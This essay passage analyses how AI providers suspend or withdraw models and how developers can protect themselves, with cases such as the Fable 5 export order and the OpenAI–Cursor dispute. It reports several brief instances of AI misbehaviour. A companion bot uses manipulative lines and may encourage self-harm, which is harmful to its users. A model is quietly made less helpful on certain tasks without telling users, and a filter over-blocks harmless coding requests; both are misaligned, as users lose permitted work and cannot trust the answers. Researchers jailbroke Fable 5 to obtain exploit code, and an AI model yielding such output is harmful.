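Here, withdrawing the model may itself cause harm. Replika's users grieved when the company changed their companions, and a sudden shutdown would be hardest on the people the provider is worried about. The developer can take milder steps, such as removing the manipulative lines that evening, not accepting new users and directing anyone in crisis to a helpline. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, follows this approach by requiring operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to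 remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. Such measures are worth trying before the provider ends thousands of relationships overnight, though the law doesn't prove that they work. If the bot is encouraging people to harm themselves and the developer can't correct it at once, the case for immediate suspension is strong.

Suppose a small company sells a tool that lawfully drafts fundraising letters for candidates in local elections. The provider permitted this until Monday, when it widened its rule on political campaigning. If the provider has learned nothing new about the letters, another month of them would add only as much harm as it accepted in each previous month. The provider can stop the tool, but that harm doesn't justify stopping it immediately instead of after 30 days.

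The argument for changing a rule within hours succeeds only if the provider discovered something serious, such as swindlers using the tool to collect donations for candidates who didn't exist. The provider should then tell the developer what it discovered. A bad newspaper story isn't enough by itself. It may draw attention to a real harm to the public, but a developer shouldn't lose a business within hours just to spare the provider embarrassment.

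Even where all four premises hold, they justify only acting before giving notice, not keeping the reasons secret afterwards, confiscating unused credits or refusing to reconsider. The Platform-to-Business Regulation sensibly allows a platform to suspend a business immediately as long as it explains why at the same time.

### Remedies and the providers' objections

A minimum notice period would most help the maker of the fundraising tool, who could finish existing orders, warn customers and look for another supplier. Thirty days seems a reasonable minimum, since all three providers already accept about that long for most changes to their terms. Users of the companion could save their conversations and say goodbye, if the developer removed the manipulative lines first. Providers should give no notice in cases of child sexual abuse material.

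Providers can object that notice gives people time to rush to use a tool before it closes. A campaign consultant who knows that the tool will close in a month might generate a year's worth of letters. Rate limits can solve most of this serious problem. The provider could hold the account to its average use over the previous three months and refuse new customers until the closing date. Providers can also object that they may not realise how dangerous a product is until the notice period has begun. They should therefore keep the right to shorten the period if new evidence appears, but they should have to explain what that evidence is.

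A developer who described a product honestly, got it approved and built what was approved has a stronger claim to a transition period, because they relied on the provider's judgment. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice when it retires a generally available model, which it does largely for its own convenience, so it could presumably tolerate a harmless product for a few months after changing its mind. Approval shouldn't protect the companion if it turned manipulative after the review, and no reviewer would knowingly have approved the production of abuse material.

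This remedy would help few developers now, because OpenAI no longer reviews ordinary applications. A provider could instead protect every account that was in good standing when it announced the new rule. It would then have to monitor some customers under the old rule and others under the new one, which would cost money and occasionally lead to mistakes. That burden seems acceptable for a few months and a limited number of accounts.

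Graduated penalties fit the companion best. The provider might start with a warning that quotes the offending lines, then stop new sign-ups, then suspend the product if the developer does nothing. OpenAI already does something similar with its seven-day warnings for GPT-5, but it also says that people who break its rules may lose access or "experience other penalties", without specifying the order or severity of those penalties. The makers of the fundraising tool need time more than a warning, since they have done nothing that needs correcting. A user who produces abuse material should get no second chance, but an honest developer who acts quickly should get one.

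Providers reply that a published scale lets dishonest customers break the rules a few times without punishment and helps them stay just below the next penalty. That is a good reason to keep detection thresholds secret and to skip steps in serious cases, but not to keep the whole scale secret. A spammer can learn the penalties by opening several accounts, while an honest developer with one account has to lose it to learn them.

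The most ambitious proposal is an independent appeal. Someone outside the team that imposed the suspension, and preferably outside the company, would read the evidence and decide within a week. The EU already certifies outside bodies to settle disputes between social media platforms and their users, although their decisions don't bind the platforms. In the abuse-material case, access would stay off during the appeal, and the main question would be whether the developer was involved. The companion might continue with stricter safeguards and no new users. The fundraising tool could run normally until the reviewer decided, because a week's delay does little harm.

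The providers' objections to this are the most serious. Spammers would appeal every suspension if appeals were free. An outside reviewer would also have to see private conversations, which is a serious risk given what happened to AI Dungeon's players. Offenders might also learn how to avoid detection from an explanation detailed enough to contest.

A refundable fee would discourage frivolous appeals, and a provider could limit appeals to paying developers who have verified their identity. The reviewer rarely needs more than the flagged passages, with names removed. Deciding how much to tell the developer is harder. For the companion and the fundraising tool, the provider can quote the rule and a few examples without revealing anything useful to criminals. For abuse material, the provider may have to withhold the examples and the detection method, and the developer would then have to trust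 the reviewer to examine evidence the developer could not see.

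## The cost of depending on one supplier

Few small developers have a right to a quick appeal, so most have to plan for losing access to the model. Their losses would depend on how much of their business they could move to another supplier.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, explains the danger with an example. The owner of a printing press prints for one publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers paying for the press ($4,000) and operating it ($1,500). Moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day. Once the press is in place, the publisher can therefore cut the price to $2,500. The owner would still have $1,000 left after operating costs and would gain nothing by leaving, but would not have bought the press on those terms.

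The $3,000 a day that the owner stands to lose is called a quasi-rent. If a second publisher would pay $3,500, the first can't push the price below that, so the owner can lose at most $2,000 a day. A fallback supplier can similarly protect a developer who has spent months fitting a product to one provider's model, even if the developer never switches.

Oliver Williamson called the change in the owner's position the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Many suppliers compete for the customer before the contract, but afterwards the customer has adapted to one of them and can no longer switch without a loss.

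In hold-up theory, the stronger partner changes the terms to get more of the money. That doesn't describe OpenAI's treatment of Samantha, since OpenAI gave up Rohrer's fees and took no share of his income. The theory does explain why a developer loses so much when a provider withdraws a model, but a large loss isn't evidence that the provider was exploiting anyone. The theory's classic example is also disputed. Klein and colleagues argued that General Motors bought Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, because Fisher had exploited their long-term contract. Ronald Coase went back to the records and concluded in 2000 that Fisher had not done so.

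### What a text product cannot take with it

A developer can copy a prompt to another model in seconds, but much of the prompt's value depends on knowing how the original model responds to it. A phrase that keeps one model in character may make another recite its instructions. A developer who has saved a few hundred good and bad conversations can test the new model against them and adjust the prompt in days. A developer who hasn't will learn about the new model's faults from customers.

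Fine-tuning is harder to move to another provider, because the developer has to pay to train the new model on the saved examples. If the old provider's model wrote some of those examples, that provider's terms may forbid using them to train another model.

Users' attachment to a model's style may not transfer to another model at all. GPT-4o's admirers objected to a successor from the same company, so a developer can't expect a companion app's users to accept a substitute just because it scores higher on tests. Past approvals don't transfer either, so a product that had passed OpenAI's review in 2021 still had to satisfy AI21's rules.

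Developers who switch suppliers can easily keep their other assets, including the customer list, the brand, the payment system and the software around the model. These may make up most of a tool that drafts fundraising letters, but a companion like Samantha is mostly the model's voice.

### What the risk does to a product's value

Suppose a product earns its developer m a month after the provider's fees, and the developer discounts future money at a rate of r a month. At the end of each month there is a probability h that the provider shuts the product down for good. The product's value today, V, is next month's income plus the value of a product that survives with probability 1 − h, all discounted by one month:

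V = (m + (1 − h) × V) / (1 + r)

Solving for V gives V = m / (r + h), so the risk of a shutdown works exactly like a higher discount rate.

With m = $10,000 and r = 1%, a product that nobody could shut down would be worth $1,000,000. A monthly shutdown risk (h) of 1% halves that to $500,000, and a risk of 5% reduces it to about $167,000. Over a year, the chance of a shutdown is 11% at the lower risk and 46% at the higher one. The lower risk might fit a recipe site and the higher one an uncensored companion, but both are guesses because providers don't publish the counts needed to estimate h.

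If the developer has a fallback that permanently preserves 60% of the income, the product would earn $6,000 a month after a shutdown and be worth $600,000 at that point. The fallback's value today is that $600,000 multiplied by h / (r + h), which accounts for both the chance of a shutdown and the wait for it. At h = 5%, the fallback adds $500,000, three times the value of the unprotected product. At h = 1%, it adds $300,000. Testing the fallback for $1,000 a month until it is needed would cost about $17,000 in present value at the higher risk.

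The calculation assumes that income and risk stay constant, that the developer can switch at once, and that the second supplier will never shut the product down. The last assumption is the least believable, because providers read the same news and face many of the same laws. If they all adopt the rule that ended the product, switching suppliers will not bring it back.

The table shows the cases in between for h = 5%. A "shared rule" is one that every supplier adopts at the same time. It can shut down the product before the developer switches suppliers, and can also close the fallback later.

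| Share of shutdown risk that comes from shared rules | Value of the product once it runs on the fallback | What the fallback adds today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| 20% | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| 50% | $171,000 | $71,000 |
| 80% | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| 100% | Never used | $0 |

The benefit of a fallback falls much faster than the shared risk rises. When half the risk comes from shared rules, the fallback loses six-sevenths of its value, and at 80% it is barely worth the cost of testing. Klyman found few restrictions common to all 30 companies he compared, which is encouraging for a developer whose product breaks only one company's rules, but less so for the makers of a sexual companion.

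### What happened to developers on other platforms

Developers change their plans when they see trouble coming, but the formula assumes they carry on as usual until the shutdown. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, studied Android developers who faced a growing threat that Google would launch an app like theirs. They compared affected apps with unaffected ones, before and after the threat increased. Developers updated the affected apps about 5% less, raised their prices by about 2%, and moved their effort to new apps and to apps Google did not threaten. Wen and Zhu note that some of the abandoned work may have been wasteful, since many apps already offered similar features.

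A platform owner's entry into a market can also help the developers already there. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (2018), Foerderer and colleagues followed 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015. Photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update than similar apps in other categories, apparently because Google had drawn attention to the whole category.

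Both studies concern competition, whereas a usage policy exists at least partly to protect people. The closest large study of a protective rule is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022), which examines the EU's privacy law using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have had hardly any users, so the count probably exaggerates the loss to the public. But the fall in new apps suggests that a strict rule also does harm that nobody complains about, because the developers affected never build anything.

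The changes at Twitter and Reddit in 2023 are better known. On 12 January, Twitter cut off the most popular independent apps, including Tweetbot and Twitterrific, without warning. Five days later it said it was enforcing "long-standing API rules", and two days after that it changed its developer agreement to ban substitutes for its own apps. The makers of Tweetbot and Twitterrific asked subscribers to give up their refunds to help the businesses survive. Twitter then ended free access for most uses. Its new basic plan cost $100 a month, and Wired reported that large customers would pay at least $42,000 a month.

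Reddit announced in April that it would charge for heavy use of its API, and at the end of May it disclosed the price, $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo, an app for reading Reddit made by Christian Selig, had sent seven billion requests in the previous month. At that rate Selig would have owed about $20 million a year. Thousands of Reddit's forums closed in protest from 12 June, but Reddit kept its price, and Apollo shut down on 30 June. Selig expected to refund about $250,000 to people who had paid for a year in advance.

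Twitter and Reddit acted mainly for commercial reasons. Twitter wanted people to use its own app, and Reddit wanted to be paid for its data. A developer can sometimes cover a price rise by charging customers more, as several smaller Reddit apps did, but charging more doesn't help when a provider forbids the stories an app generates. Reddit's readers also want Reddit's own conversations, which no other company can supply, while a story app can at least try another model. Apollo's closure is therefore weak evidence of how many text products would survive the loss of one provider.

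Selig owed refunds because he had sold a year of service that he could supply only as long as Reddit's terms allowed. A developer takes the same risk by selling annual subscriptions to a chatbot whose API provider can end service on 30 days' notice.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Until June 2026, a product that broke no rules seemed to be at risk mainly from a commercial dispute or the retirement of the model it used. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, the company received a US export-control order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff.

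Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers that evening. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) also thought it impractical to block only foreign nationals. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at particular AI models.

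The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in restoring its product, but it named the models, so anyone with access to them and to Amazon's report could check its results. Whoever was right about the danger, downstream developers had not caused it and could not have avoided the shutdown by following the usage policy more carefully.

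The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services, including its API, the next day, after an absence of nearly 19 days. Customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, help write standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. The commerce secretary described the aim as "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

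Neither Anthropic nor its customers seem to have published a figure for what downstream firms lost. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, who wrote that researchers in Britain had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it. Such early use is unsurprising for a model that had been out for three days. Few firms could have tuned a product to it by then, and all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

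In the example above, a product that ran only on Fable 5 would have lost a little over $6,000 if it had earned nothing for 19 days and then got every customer back. The harder problem was that nobody knew on 12 June how long the ban would last. A developer who rebuilt the product for another model would have wasted much of the work if access returned in three weeks, but waiting might have meant losing the customers for good.

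A second model from the same company was an adequate fallback this time. It would be useless if a government restricted the whole company, and a second American company might not help if the government applied the same standard to every provider. Anthropic warned in its statement that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Carns concluded that countries can't count on permanent access to models developed elsewhere. For a British developer, a supplier under another government is better protection against such an order than a second supplier in California, although its model may be weaker.

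Developers also got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice to the user.

On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, noticed a passage in its documentation. It said that Anthropic had decided to make the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models, and that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) objected that ordinary companies now train small models too. He had trained one to rank search results for his app. If Claude gave him bad advice about it, he wouldn't be able to tell whether Claude had made a mistake or Anthropic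 was limiting its help.

Ready's complaint is valid within its limits, because a fallback helps only developers who know that their first supplier has failed. That remains true even though Anthropic put the share of developers affected at 0.03% and secrecy makes it harder for competitors to get around the limit.

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with the coding tool Cursor was more like an ordinary commercial quarrel. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to end their contract on 12 November, using a clause that let it cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. It would keep supplying its existing models until then but would not add new ones.

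OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX, which by then included Twitter and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, would keep to its terms. Twitter had broken an earlier contract after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. These were reasonable grounds for caution, but caution also served OpenAI's commercial interests, because xAI's Grok models compete with OpenAI's and the two sides had spent much of the year in court.

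Cursor was in a much stronger position than Rohrer had been. It said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of its traffic. It already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Anthropic announced that it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor, and Cursor's co-founder said the company was in talks with OpenAI (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*).

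If Cursor's income were proportional to traffic, losing all of those requests would have cut it by about 5%. The loss could easily have been smaller, since customers could have switched models or paid OpenAI directly by entering their own API keys. But traffic is an imperfect measure of value, because some customers may use OpenAI's models only for the hardest tasks and still choose Cursor because it has them. Missing new models could also have hurt Cursor more than losing the old ones, since programmers tend to want the latest.

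On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline and left Cursor's access in place, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. On 2 December, the companies announced a new agreement. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained the whole GPT-6 family. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) also describes the deal as a reversal.

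OpenAI said it had obtained stronger protections for how customers could use its models and their outputs. On a cynical reading, it threatened to leave to get better terms, which is close to what Klein and colleagues had in mind. The threat can't have been overwhelming if Cursor needed OpenAI for only 5% of its traffic. OpenAI was also at risk, because if a customer used its models' outputs to train a rival, ending the contract would not undo the training. The companies haven't published the terms, so it is impossible to tell which gave up more.

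Klein and colleagues expected firms to escape hold-up by merging with the partner they depended on. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor gave it a model maker as its owner, but Cursor nearly lost another supplier as a result. In 2025, Anthropic cut Windsurf's supply merely because OpenAI might buy the company. A small developer who hopes to sell the business one day should check what each supplier can do after a change of owner.

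In a commercial dispute, a second supplier is excellent protection because it wants the business that the first one turns away. Anthropic had good reason to offer Cursor more capacity when OpenAI threatened to leave. It would have had no such reason if Cursor had been generating something that Anthropic also forbids. In the table, a commercial refusal belongs near the top row and a ban on the gravest content near the bottom.

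### Open-weight models as insurance

An open-weight model protects a developer against both kinds of refusal. Several hosting companies can run the same model, so if one drops a developer, the developer can move to another and keep their prompts and fine-tuning. If every host refuses, the developer can run the model on their own machines.

An open-weight model can be a good fallback even if it performs poorly. Suppose half the risk of a shutdown comes from rules that providers share. A hosted fallback that keeps 60% of the income then adds only $71,000, while an open-weight model that keeps 30%, but that nobody can withdraw, adds $250,000. The second figure assumes customers will accept the same model indefinitely. If the product's income fell by 3% a month as better models appeared elsewhere, the open-weight fallback would add only about $62,000. To keep the advantage, the developer has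 to replace the model from time to time, which is possible only if companies keep publishing good open-weight models.

Running a model is also expensive for a small product. OpenAI designed its open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to fit on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If one rents for $2 an hour, keeping it on all month costs about $1,460. A model that needs eight would cost nearly $11,700, more than the monthly income in the example. A hosting company that charges by the token is usually cheaper for a product with few users, because many customers share the machines.

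But paying for an idle machine makes little sense. The developer can store the file, run the saved test conversations on it every month or two, and rent a processor only when the provider gives notice or cuts the product off. Switching might take a day or two if the prompts are ready. A router would make it quicker, provided OpenAI has approved that router to carry its models. Latitude went further and rebuilt AI Dungeon so that it no longer depended on any one supplier.

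A downloaded model keeps working whether or not the provider was right to cut off a developer, so it protects offenders as well as honest storytellers. The US government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, but it has no comparable way to withdraw model weights that people have already copied. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that reproduced Amazon's exploit in Anthropic's tests, and Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi models.

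Keeping an open-weight fallback isn't necessarily wrong. The weights are already public, and someone determined to misuse them doesn't need a story app. One more product that uses them for ordinary fiction adds little to that danger, provided its developer takes over the provider's safety work. That means choosing a filter, setting its threshold, handling complaints and watching for abuse, all of which take time that the rental price doesn't include. App stores, payment companies and the law can still shut down a developer who neglects this work. But if a user starts producing abuse material on the developer's own server, no provider will block the request or send a warning, and the developer may be the only person able to notice.
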